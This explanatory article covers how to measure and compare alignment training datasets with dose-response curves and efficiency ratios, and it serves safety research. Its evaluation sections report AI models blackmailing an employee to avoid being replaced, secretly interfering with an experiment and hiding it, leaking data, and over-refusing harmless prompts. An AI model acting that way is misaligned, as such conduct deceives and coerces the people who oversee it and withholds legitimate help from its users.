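# Dose-response measurement of alignment fine-tuning data

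## What is being measured when alignment datasets are compared

Companies that build large language models train them partly on alignment data, which is text intended to make the models behave well. Examples include conversations in which an assistant declines to help with a burglary and essays on how an AI system should act. A developer with two such datasets that both make a model safer may want to know which one improves safety more per token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which models process text). The developer may also want to know whether the answer will hold for the next model and after further training.

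Pharmacologists measure a drug's effect with a dose-response curve, which plots the effect against the amount given. Some AI researchers now treat training data in a similar way. The method needs care because "amount", "effect" and even "model" can each mean several things, and a dataset that ranks first under one meaning may not under another.

### Where alignment data enters training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports pretraining Meta's open models of that name on 2 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, including an unpleasant one, but does not consistently act as an assistant. At this stage, developers influence the model's later behavior mostly by choosing what text to filter out.

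Midtraining comes next in many recent pipelines, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages that mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, into general text. The phase is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than the final stages. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it mainly as a way to build skills. Developers can also use it to train a model on documents about how an AI should behave, which is alignment midtraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic with stories about AIs that act admirably and with machine-written documents about the company's constitution, which states the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. They call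 the technique synthetic document fine-tuning; it is also known as "model spec midtraining".

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns to produce similar answers. This is the most familiar use of alignment data. For Llama 2, annotators wrote prompts they thought would provoke bad behaviour, then wrote the safe reply the model should give. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 fine-tuning examples of all kinds, after finding that tens of thousands gave good results.

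In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the method uses human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then uses its scores to adjust the original model. The alignment data consists of preferences and prompts. Touvron and colleagues gathered only a few thousand supervised safety demonstrations before switching entirely to this method for safety. Example counts are hard to compare between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because a supervised example contains the answer to imitate, while a reinforcement learning example may be only a prompt that the model attempts many times.

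### Dose, response and the terms around them

The dose is the amount of alignment data a model trains on. Researchers count it in examples, in tokens, or in the tokens on which they compute the loss, the error signal used to adjust the model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Its examples from the how-to site wikiHow averaged 12 tokens of prompt and 1,811 of answer, while those from a collection of language tasks averaged 236 and 92. Many recipes, including Llama 2's, compute the loss only on the answer. Under that rule, a typical wikiHow example supplies about 20 times as many loss tokens as a typical language task, though each counts as one example. The number of passes over the data also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 passes, while Meta trained Llama 2 for two.

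The response is the measured change in a safety behaviour. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents and stories lowered a model's rate of blackmail on a test from 65% to 19%. This is a drop of 46 percentage points, or about 71% in relative terms, and a comparison has to use the same scale throughout.

A dose-response curve plots response against dose, with the rest of the training recipe stated. In the simplest version, a developer trains identical copies of a model on 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and plots the rate of harmful answers at each dose. Comparing the curves for two datasets shows how much of each produces the same response, and dividing one amount by the other gives the efficiency ratio.

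Researchers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been through pretraining. In dose-response work, it is more useful to apply the term to whatever model receives the alignment data, and to say which kind it is. LIMA started from a purely pretrained 65-billion-parameter model. Some of Anthropic's experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, a finished assistant that had already been through safety training, so there was much less for a thousand examples to add.

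Demonstration data consists of chat or tool-use transcripts that show the assistant behaving as intended. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained on pairs such as a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house and a polite refusal. Replay data is ordinary training data, such as the general web text in a midtraining mix, that developers include so the model keeps its general abilities. Adding replay data changes the training mix but not the dose. For example, 1,000 refusals alone and 1,000 refusals scattered among 20,000 everyday instructions are the same dose, counted in examples, but are unlikely to produce the same model.

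Out-of-distribution means unlike the training data in format, situation or the model's role. The difference can be as slight as phrasing a request on the same topic as an instruction instead of a question. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions did.

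### A test of what a model does unprompted

Much of the recent work measures the response with the agentic misalignment evaluation, which Anthropic published in 2025. In this test, the model acts as an email agent at a fictional company. Its opening instructions give it a goal, which in the standard version is to serve American interests. The emails then reveal that the company has changed direction and is about to wipe and replace the model. They also reveal that Kyle, the employee it would have to stop to prevent this, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object through proper channels, or blackmail Kyle.

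Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public software version of the test, adds a scenario in which the model can leak confidential information and another in which it can prevent a rescue from a fire in a data centre. The user can also remove the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals. A second language model marks each response 1 if the tested model took the harmful action and 0 if it did not. The score is the average over repeated runs, so 0.9 means the model took the harmful action in 90% of runs.

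The blackmail test is a honeypot evaluation, which gives a model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. A dose-response study can use the blackmail rate to compare two versions of one model under identical pressure. Anthropic stressed that it had set up the scenarios to limit the model's choices (Fortune, 2025), so the rate does not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

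Even then, the measured rate is sensitive to how the evaluation is run. Inspect Evals lists its own results, from ten runs each, beside Anthropic's originals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed at similar rates in both, 90% in Inspect Evals and 96% in Anthropic's results, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were 30% and 65%. In a leaking scenario without the replacement threat, Opus 4 leaked in all ten Inspect Evals runs, compared with 57% of Anthropic's. If the true rate were 57%, the chance of ten leaks in ten runs would be less than 1 in 200, so some difference in software, settings or grading probably accounts for part of the gap. For this reason, a dose-response curve should not combine rates from two laboratories.

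A second difficulty is that the test is saturated. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on it. The test therefore can't distinguish between two datasets that both reduce blackmail to zero, whatever their doses. A zero also doesn't mean that the broader problem is gone. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models in new scenarios, including one where an AI laboratory was running an experiment to which the model had objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in 5 of 20 but told the team each time. The 95% confidence interval for 5 in 20 is about 11% to 47%, and the researchers warn against using 20 runs to rank models.

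### Refusal, and too much of it

Lynch and colleagues also distinguish harmful compliance from agentic misalignment. In harmful compliance, a user asks for something harmful and the model complies. In agentic misalignment, the model acts without being asked, on a motive of its own and against its instructions. The older and far more common refusal benchmarks test only harmful compliance, by counting how many dangerous requests the model turns down. A model trained on a dataset full of refusals can score very well on these benchmarks even if the dataset contains no examples of an agent that has access to an inbox and stands to lose something.

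A model that refused every request would score perfectly on a refusal benchmark but be useless, so researchers also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) but not how to kill a person. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the standing instructions that Meta originally supplied with the model, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Because removing these instructions changed the refusal rates without any retraining, there is good reason to hold such instructions fixed when comparing datasets.

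Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the two failures as a pair of conditional probabilities:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe output | toxic prompt)

Across 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe output on toxic ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave unsafe output on 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. By contrast, the earlier *OR-Bench* (2024), which collects 80,000 safe prompts that models might reject, found that safer models mostly over-refused more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Different definitions of safety explain at least some of this disagreement. *OR-Bench* counted a model as safe when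 it rejected toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas also accepted a harmless answer, so a model could be safe in their audit while refusing little. The two studies also tested different models. Under either result, a comparison of datasets needs both rates to distinguish a dataset that teaches judgement from one that only teaches refusal.

### The first safety-data curves

The idea that alignment might need very little data goes back mainly to LIMA, published in May 2023. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a small, carefully chosen dataset should be enough. People judged answers from their model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In a separate sweep on a smaller model, using up to 16 times more data did not improve results.

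That flat curve plots helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT, not safety, though people have often read it more broadly. LIMA's training set included only 13 examples that dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Results from a single dose cannot show how much the 13 examples contributed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) later compared LIMA's data with 1,000 examples drawn from the task under test, such as school mathematics. At the same dose, the task-specific examples produced much better results.

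The Llama 2 report, published two months after LIMA, includes a dose-response curve for safety data. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of roughly 100,000 safety samples. As the dose increased, safety scores from their reward model rose markedly and helpfulness scores stayed level. False refusals also increased, though they remained rare on ordinary prompts, at around 0.05% even with the full pool. They were much more frequent on 210 borderline prompts written to look alarming, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

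Bianchi and colleagues worked at a far smaller scale that autumn. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday instructions and found that 500 to 1,000 were enough to make the model substantially less harmful. With 2,000, the model gave exaggerated refusals to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability hardly changed at any dose. The safety curve had begun to flatten while exaggerated refusals were still increasing, so a plot of safety alone would not have shown the reason to stop adding safety examples.

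These early sweeps varied the amount of data and kept most other things fixed. Later studies also examine how closely the training data resembles the test, and Anthropic's claim of a 28-fold reduction in tokens comes from such a comparison. The effect of the base model is also unsettled. Bianchi and colleagues did not know whether larger models would need more safety examples. Touvron and colleagues remarked, without giving figures, that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer safety examples.

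Another measure is persistence, the share of the alignment gain that remains after later training. Measuring it requires a control model that had only the later training. Suppose alignment data lowers a model's rate of harmful actions from 40% to 10%. After the same coding training, the aligned model's rate is 25% and the control's is 40%. The 15-point difference is half of the original 30-point gain, so persistence is 50%. If the control's rate had also dropped to 25%, none of the remaining improvement could be credited to the alignment data, even though the aligned model's own score would be the same.

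## How to calculate a fair efficiency ratio

Suppose 1 million tokens of one dataset cut a model's blackmail rate from 40% to 20%, and a second dataset needs 10 million tokens to do the same. The efficiency ratio at a 20% blackmail rate is 10, but at 4% it might be only 3. Whether one ratio holds at every blackmail rate depends on the shapes of the two datasets' dose-response curves. Researchers who test vaccines, drugs and weedkillers have worked out the conditions in some detail.

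### Reading the gap between two curves

Let m0 be the misbehaviour rate of a model that got no alignment data, and m the rate after a dose D. The fraction of the original misbehaviour that remains is r = m/m0. Write A(r) for the dose of dataset A that brings the fraction down to r, and B(r) for the dose of dataset B that does so. Then:

- efficiency ratio at r = B(r) / A(r)

A ratio above 1 means A needs less data. The model used to measure m0 should be trained on the same recipe, including any replay data, but without the alignment data, because ordinary training can change a safety score by itself.

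The efficiency ratio compares the doses at which the two curves reach the developer's target rate. This is a horizontal comparison on a plot with dose on the x-axis. A vertical comparison fixes the dose and compares the rates. The horizontal comparison matters most to someone who has to produce the data, and the vertical one to someone with limited room for it in a training run.

Vertical comparisons take less compute because they need only two trained models and a control. A horizontal comparison needs at least one dose on either side of the target rate for each curve. Calculating one gap from the other requires knowing how steep the curves are. For example, if one dataset levels off at a 5% misbehaviour rate and another at 4%, the vertical gap at high doses is only one percentage point, but no amount of the first dataset will bring the rate down to 4%.

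### When one number is enough

A single ratio holds at every rate if B(r) = k × A(r) for some constant k. Taking logarithms gives log B(r) = log A(r) + log k, so on a logarithmic dose axis, B's curve is A's curve shifted sideways by log k. Biologists call such curves parallel, or similar, and call k the relative potency.

Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues (2006), in *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves*, warned that treating curves as similar when they are not can greatly distort the ratio away from the 50% effect level. They were writing about herbicides, where that level is seldom the one that matters. Weed control depends on the dose that produces 90% of the effect, and studies of crop tolerance look at the dose that produces 10%. A safety team likewise usually wants to cut the rate of blackmail by much more than half.

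The usual way to check for parallel curves is to fit a formula to each one. Log-logistic models are by far the most common choice, according to Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*. For a misbehaviour rate that falls with dose, the standard version is:

- m = c + (m0 − c) / (1 + (D/D50)^h)

The rate starts at m0 and falls towards a lower limit, c. D50 is the dose at which the rate is halfway between m0 and c, and h sets the steepness. Two such curves are parallel only if they share m0, c and h, in which case the ratio of their D50s is the efficiency ratio at every rate. Two datasets tested on the same base model share m0 but may differ in c and h. Estimating D50, h and c takes at least three nonzero doses, and checking whether the formula fits takes a few more.

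Laboratories that measure the strength of medicines check that the dose-response curves have similar shapes before they report a ratio. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on an ingredient of whooping cough vaccine, compares each sample with a reference and requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50. The interval for the ratio of their upper limits must lie between 0.50 and 2.00. An earlier version of the method relied partly on a significance test that passed the curves if it found no significant difference between them. Used alone, such a test passes noisy data more easily, because a small, scattered experiment is unlikely to show a significant difference even when one exists.

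Once the curves pass, the laboratory can fit them together. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a paper on a cancer drug, gave the sample and the standard the same limits and slope and let only the midpoints differ. This uses all the data to estimate the one number of interest. Researchers comparing alignment datasets could do the same, though they would have to choose their own margins, preferably before seeing the results.

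### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. Let the lower limit be zero, so that the remaining misbehaviour is m/m0 = 1 / (1 + (D/D50)^h). Dataset A has a D50 of 1 million tokens and h = 1. Dataset B has a D50 of 10 million tokens and h = 2. Rearranging the formula gives the dose for any target:

- D = D50 × (1/r − 1)^(1/h)

If misbehaviour is to fall to a tenth of its original rate, the term in brackets is 10 − 1 = 9. Dataset A needs 1 million × 9 = 9 million tokens, and dataset B needs 10 million × √9 = 30 million.

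| Remaining misbehaviour (m/m0) | Dose of A | Dose of B | Efficiency ratio (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| a tenth | 9 million | 30 million | 3.3 |
| a hundredth | 99 million | 99.5 million | about 1 |
| a thousandth | 999 million | 316 million | 0.3 |

The ratio in this example is 10 / √(1/r − 1), which falls as the target gets stricter. The curves cross at 100 million tokens, where both datasets leave 1/101 of the misbehaviour, and B is more efficient for any stricter target. Two researchers using the same models at different targets could therefore truthfully report that A is ten times as efficient and that B needs about a third as much data. The slopes differ by a factor of two, so the pair would fail the vaccine laboratory's test, and neither researcher should quote a ratio without its response level.

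The vertical reading, which compares misbehavior rates at the same dose, also changes with the dose. If the base model misbehaves 40% of the time, 1 million tokens of A reduce the rate to 20%, while 1 million tokens of B reduce it only to 39.6%. A team that ran a small pilot at that dose would probably discard B. At 10 million tokens, the rates are 3.6% for A and 20% for B, and at 100 million both are 0.4%.

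Reversals of this kind are a known problem in toxicology. A project description at the US National Institutes of Health notes that a relative potency can cross 1, so that one chemical is stronger than another at some doses or responses and weaker at others. *Is Mixtures’ Additivity Supported by Empirical Data?* describes a real case in which the ratio between the doses of two industrial fluorinated chemicals varied with the size of their effect on zebrafish embryos.

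Unequal lower limits cause a subtler error. Suppose a third dataset can't reduce misbehaviour below 20% of its original rate at any dose. Its D50 is then the dose that leaves 60%, halfway between 100% and 20%, whereas A's D50 is the dose that leaves 50%. Dividing one D50 by the other therefore compares the dose for a 40% reduction with the dose for a 50% reduction. If the target is a tenth of the original rate, no dose of the third dataset reaches it, and its table entry should be "not reached".

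*Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011) suggests reporting the ratio as a function instead of a single number. The function can run over the response itself or over the percentage of each curve's own range, and the right choice depends on why the curves' limits differ. For alignment data, they might differ because one dataset's demonstrations never cover one kind of temptation. The developer should then compare actual rates, because the data caused the shortfall. If the limits differ because one laboratory's grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and another's flags none, there is a case for rescaling, though running both models through one grader would be better.

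### What counts as a dose

The calculation assumes that the doses of A and B are in the same unit, but equal numbers of examples can contain very different amounts of text. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing 10,000 worked mathematics solutions from a pool of about 93,000. The solutions chosen by one method contained 34.9 million tokens, while the longest solutions contained 142.3 million, 4.1 times as many.

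The longest solutions look like better data than a random selection when data is counted in examples, with an average score of 58.7 on eight mathematics benchmarks against 55.0 for the random set. But they also contained 2.4 times as many tokens, so we can't tell from the scores whether the examples were better or the model simply trained on more text. Extra length doesn't always help. In the same study's programming experiments, the longest examples had 1.8 times as many tokens as a random set and did worse on both benchmarks. Lee and colleagues plotted their results against both examples and tokens, so readers can see how much an advantage depends on the unit. They used reasoning data, not safety data, but the calculation is the same for any text.

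When the recipe computes the loss only on the answer, two datasets can differ far more in loss tokens than in total tokens. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) lists average example lengths for several fine-tuning datasets. In ARC, a set of school science questions, the average example has about 266 question tokens and a one-token answer. In a sample of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the average example has 88 prompt tokens and 676 answer tokens. A thousand Alpaca examples therefore contain 2.9 times as many total tokens as a thousand ARC examples, and 676 times as many loss tokens.

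The choice of unit matters particularly when a developer compares documents with demonstrations. Training on documents usually computes the loss on every token, whereas training on a chat transcript may compute it only on a short reply that follows a long scenario. Total tokens are a reasonable measure of how much compute the training uses, and loss tokens of how much text the model is learning to produce. The number of examples may be the best measure of human effort if people write or check them one at a time. A ratio of 10 in one of these units can be 2 or 50 in another, so the only safe choice is to report the ratio in all three.

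### More data usually means more training

Most sweeps fix the number of passes over the data, known as epochs. The number of optimizer steps, in which the training software adjusts the model, then grows with the dataset:

- steps = examples × epochs / batch size

With three epochs and 32 examples per batch, training on 1,000 examples takes about 94 steps, and training on 10,000 takes about 938. If the larger dataset works better, some of the benefit may come from the extra steps. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) give this caution about their own sweep over preference pairs, which they say measures practical scaling under a fixed recipe.

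*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the number of distinct examples while holding the number of updates constant. With a batch size of one, for example, 1,000 examples seen ten times and 10,000 seen once both give 10,000 updates. Two base models trained on long worked reasoning did better on mathematics and science tests with fewer examples and more repetition. If safety data behaves the same way, a sweep with a fixed number of epochs understates how well small doses can work. Safety data may behave differently, because a model that memorises a few hundred refusals could easily do worse on requests unlike them.

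Repetition also makes the number of tokens seen larger than the number of unique tokens. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites earlier pretraining work in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as good as new text for the same amount of compute, with diminishing returns after that. It also warns that small trial runs repeat documents less often than longer runs with the same mix. If a fixed set of alignment documents makes up 1% of the mix, a run ten times as long repeats them ten times as often, so a ratio from the short run applies to a different treatment from the one in the long run.

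No single design removes the problem. With equal epochs, larger doses get more training steps, and with equal steps, smaller doses are repeated more often. A developer can hold both constant by adding replay data to the smaller doses, but this dilutes the alignment data. Running the comparison at equal epochs and again at equal steps, for one or two doses, would show whether the ranking depends on the choice. If A needs a tenth of the data in both comparisons, extra training probably doesn't explain its advantage.

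### Tuning each dataset separately

Training on both datasets with identical settings can be unfair because the settings may suit one dataset better than the other. This is particularly true of the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model.

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared the 1,000 examples of LIMA with the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs. Which dataset did better depended on the combination. For instance, the Alpaca examples did better under five and LIMA did better under two others. The best settings used 15 epochs, whereas most earlier studies that trained this model on 1,000 examples used three. They recommend reporting each dataset's results at its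 own best setting, and on that comparison the Alpaca examples arguably win.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found similar reversals in pretraining. A slight increase in learning rate was enough to change which of two versions of a web dataset gave the better small model. They explain this by approximating the effect of a single training step on the loss measured on held-out text:

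- change in loss ≈ −η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the direction in which the training data pushes the model, v is the corresponding direction for the held-out text, and H describes how sharply the held-out loss curves. The first term measures how well the two directions agree, and it dominates when η is small. The second term grows with the square of η, so at a higher learning rate it can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking.

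Wang and colleagues recommend using a very low learning rate for small trial runs. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between a small model and a larger, tuned one above 0.95. The method may not work for alignment experiments, because they ranked datasets by loss, which responds to tiny changes in a model, while a blackmail rate may not move until the model has changed a lot.

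To calculate a fair efficiency ratio, a developer would ideally tune the settings separately for each dose of each dataset, with the same number of trials for both datasets. The tuning should use different scenarios from the final test. Otherwise, a developer who tries 16 settings and keeps the one with the lowest blackmail rate will partly be selecting for luck.

### Chance in training and testing

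Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the random seed. In the invented example, a nine-point swing centred on 20% is as large as the effect of multiplying the dose of dataset A by 2.5. With only one run per dataset, an apparent twofold difference in efficiency could easily be noise.

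One way to judge a difference is to compare it with the spread between seeds. *DACE* (2026) does this for two methods of safety training, using three seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model. The main safety differences between the methods were ten to a hundred times the spread. Small differences in instruction following and in answering harmless requests were not clearly larger than the spread, and *DACE* treats them as noise. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

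The test also adds randomness, because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Small test sets make the results noisier. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained one configuration twice, tested it on ten prompts each time, and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a difference of two answers. The paper gives a 95% interval of 24% to 76% for a rate of 50% on ten prompts.

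Rates near zero need far more test runs than rates in the middle. For an observed rate p in n runs, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is:

- (p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table below shows the intervals for an observed rate of 1%. The last column gives the doses of dataset A that would produce the rates in each interval, assuming a 40% baseline and the invented curve.

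| Test runs | Misbehaved | 95% interval for the rate | Matching doses of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 6 to 225 million tokens |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 21 to 73 million tokens |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 32 to 48 million tokens |

With 100 runs, a score of 1% is compatible with doses that differ by a factor of more than 30, so an efficiency ratio at that level is almost meaningless. A score of zero has the same problem, because the confidence interval for 0 in 100 extends to 3.7%. A developer needs about 80 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 20%, but about 2,300 for the same chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1%, which is also a halving.

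Developers can avoid some of this by choosing a target well above zero, or by finding a harder test on which neither dataset reaches it. Both choices have a drawback if the curves are not parallel, because the ratio at an easy target may not hold at the strict one that matters. Extra runs of one scenario are also no substitute for extra scenarios. Ten thousand repetitions of the blackmail test measure the rate on that test very precisely, but they do not measure leaking or sabotage.

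The most important interval is the one around the ratio. A simple way to estimate it is to resample the training seeds and test results with replacement, refit both curves, recompute the ratio, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. If the middle 95% of the ratios run from 0.8 to 12, the experiment has not established which dataset is more efficient.

### Safety measures that disagree

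Even with precise rates, the answer can depend on what the grader measures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on ordinary datasets and tested each saved version, or checkpoint, with 1,840 unsafe requests. One automated grader, Llama Guard, classified each answer as harmful or not. Another, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, classified it as compliance or refusal. The two often disagreed about the same checkpoints. On the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs of training on Alpaca while compliance rose overall.

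A compliance grader and a harmfulness grader can disagree and both be right, because a harmless answer to an unsafe request counts as compliance but not as harm. A dataset that teaches outright refusal will tend to look efficient on a compliance measure, while one that teaches careful answers may look efficient only on a harmfulness measure. The efficiency ratio between the two datasets could be above 1 on one measure and below 1 on the other.

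The choice of test requests also affects the result. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench requests, but more often on requests from another collection, BeaverTails. The same grader scored both sets of answers.

Graders can also mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer safety prompts with single letters, and Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 49%, up from 27% before training, though much of its output was incoherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, a score of how predictable text is to another language model, alongside any safety rate. The opposite mistake is just as possible with alignment data, because a model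 that can no longer hold a conversation will score as safe on a blackmail test.

### The price of a token

An efficiency ratio doesn't account for differences in what tokens cost to produce. Some alignment data comes straight from a language model, while other data needs several drafts, a filter that discards most of them, and a person to check the rest. If A costs eight times as much per token as B, then at an efficiency ratio of 10, A costs only 20% less than B for the same response. At a ratio of 3.3, A costs more than B.

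Selecting examples also takes compute. To choose its 10,000 mathematics examples, *DeGMatch* computed a gradient, the adjustment that an example would make to the model, for each of 30,000 candidates. Training compute doesn't include that work. A developer who expects to train many models on the finished dataset can spread the work of building it over all of them, so a dataset that takes more work to build but needs few training tokens makes more sense for a large laboratory than for someone training one model.

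### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Use one base model for both datasets, and state whether it has already had safety training.
- Train a control on the full recipe without the alignment data.
- Give every dose in examples, total tokens and loss tokens, and separate unique tokens from tokens seen.
- Report epochs, batch size and optimizer steps, and repeat part of the comparison at equal steps.
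- Tune the settings for each dataset separately, with the same number of trials and on scenarios kept out of the final test.
- Choose doses on both sides of the target rate, and do not extrapolate beyond the largest.
- State the response level with every ratio, and quote a single ratio only if the slopes and limits match within margins chosen in advance.
- Train with several seeds, and give an interval for the ratio as well as for the rates.
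- Check that the number of test runs can distinguish the rates in question, especially below about 5%.
- Measure harmful answers, refusals, over-refusal and coherence on the same checkpoints.
- Report what each dataset cost to produce, including discarded drafts.
- If the claim is about a finished product, measure persistence after the later training stages too.

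## One-point comparisons: ethical advice against rehearsed test scenarios

Anthropic's 28-fold figure comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 that the company published in May 2026. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of transcript. In one, an AI agent faces a temptation much like those in the blackmail test and resists it. In the other, a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. About 3 million tokens of the advice transcripts reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts.

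In a one-point comparison, researchers train on each dataset at one dose, or very few, and compare the results. This requires few training runs and can reveal a large difference, but it shows little of either dose-response curve. In this case, the team measured the effect of the rehearsed scenarios at two doses and of the full advice dataset at only one.

Anthropic pretrained Sonnet 4 before releasing the blackmail test, so the model can't have learned about the scenario during pretraining. The response was the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot evaluations, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The average was 22% without further training.

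### Rehearsing the test

For the first dataset, the team had Claude write tens of thousands of synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios with the same structure as the tests. Each gives the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one published example, the AI assesses damage to fishing boats, and a trial will decide whether it or a rival system handles all repairs in the region. The rival's hurried inspections have missed serious faults. Staff suggest in emails that the AI sabotage the rival, and it refuses.

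In the simplest version, the team sampled answers to these scenarios and used a second language model to discard any in which the AI misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%. This is a weak result given that every transcript showed correct behaviour in a situation very close to the test. Filtering with the preference model that scores answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well. The team thinks the preference model scored such cases inaccurately.

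*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result with Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on machine-written tool-use transcripts made the model leak confidential information more often, and filtering the most harmful dataset did not meaningfully lower the rate. A filter based only on actions keeps the rest of each transcript, including how the AI talks about its choice.

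Kutasov and colleagues then changed how they sampled the answers, adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They removed these additions before training, so the model learned to give such answers without them. The most effective addition told the AI to admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules, and argue against rules it found unjust while leaving the decision to humans. In one resulting transcript, the AI has the chance to falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison with another system. It lists its obligations, then plans to object to the comparison through proper channels.

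With about 29 million tokens of these transcripts, misalignment fell from 15% to about 3%. The two versions used the same kind of scenario, nearly the same dose and the same rule about which actions to keep, so the drop is good evidence that the content of the answers matters. The team concludes that a model learns more from admirable reasoning than from correct actions alone.

A small experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) supports but complicates that conclusion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then tested it on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training answer also stated the rule. But adding a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised the rate to 62.5%, which they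 can't explain. Some of the improvement from Anthropic's honeypot data could also come from something other than the reasons it contains. Training on answers of the same length, with neutral text in place of the ethical reasoning, would be one way to check.

Increasing the improved honeypot dataset to about 85 million tokens brought misalignment down to about 1%.

### Advising someone else

In the second dataset, "difficult advice", the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution. In a published example, which the team chose at random, the user is a security architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.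 Claude declines to name a number, asks whether the faults behind an earlier automated blackout have been fixed, and suggests automatic action only for defences that are low-impact and easy to reverse.

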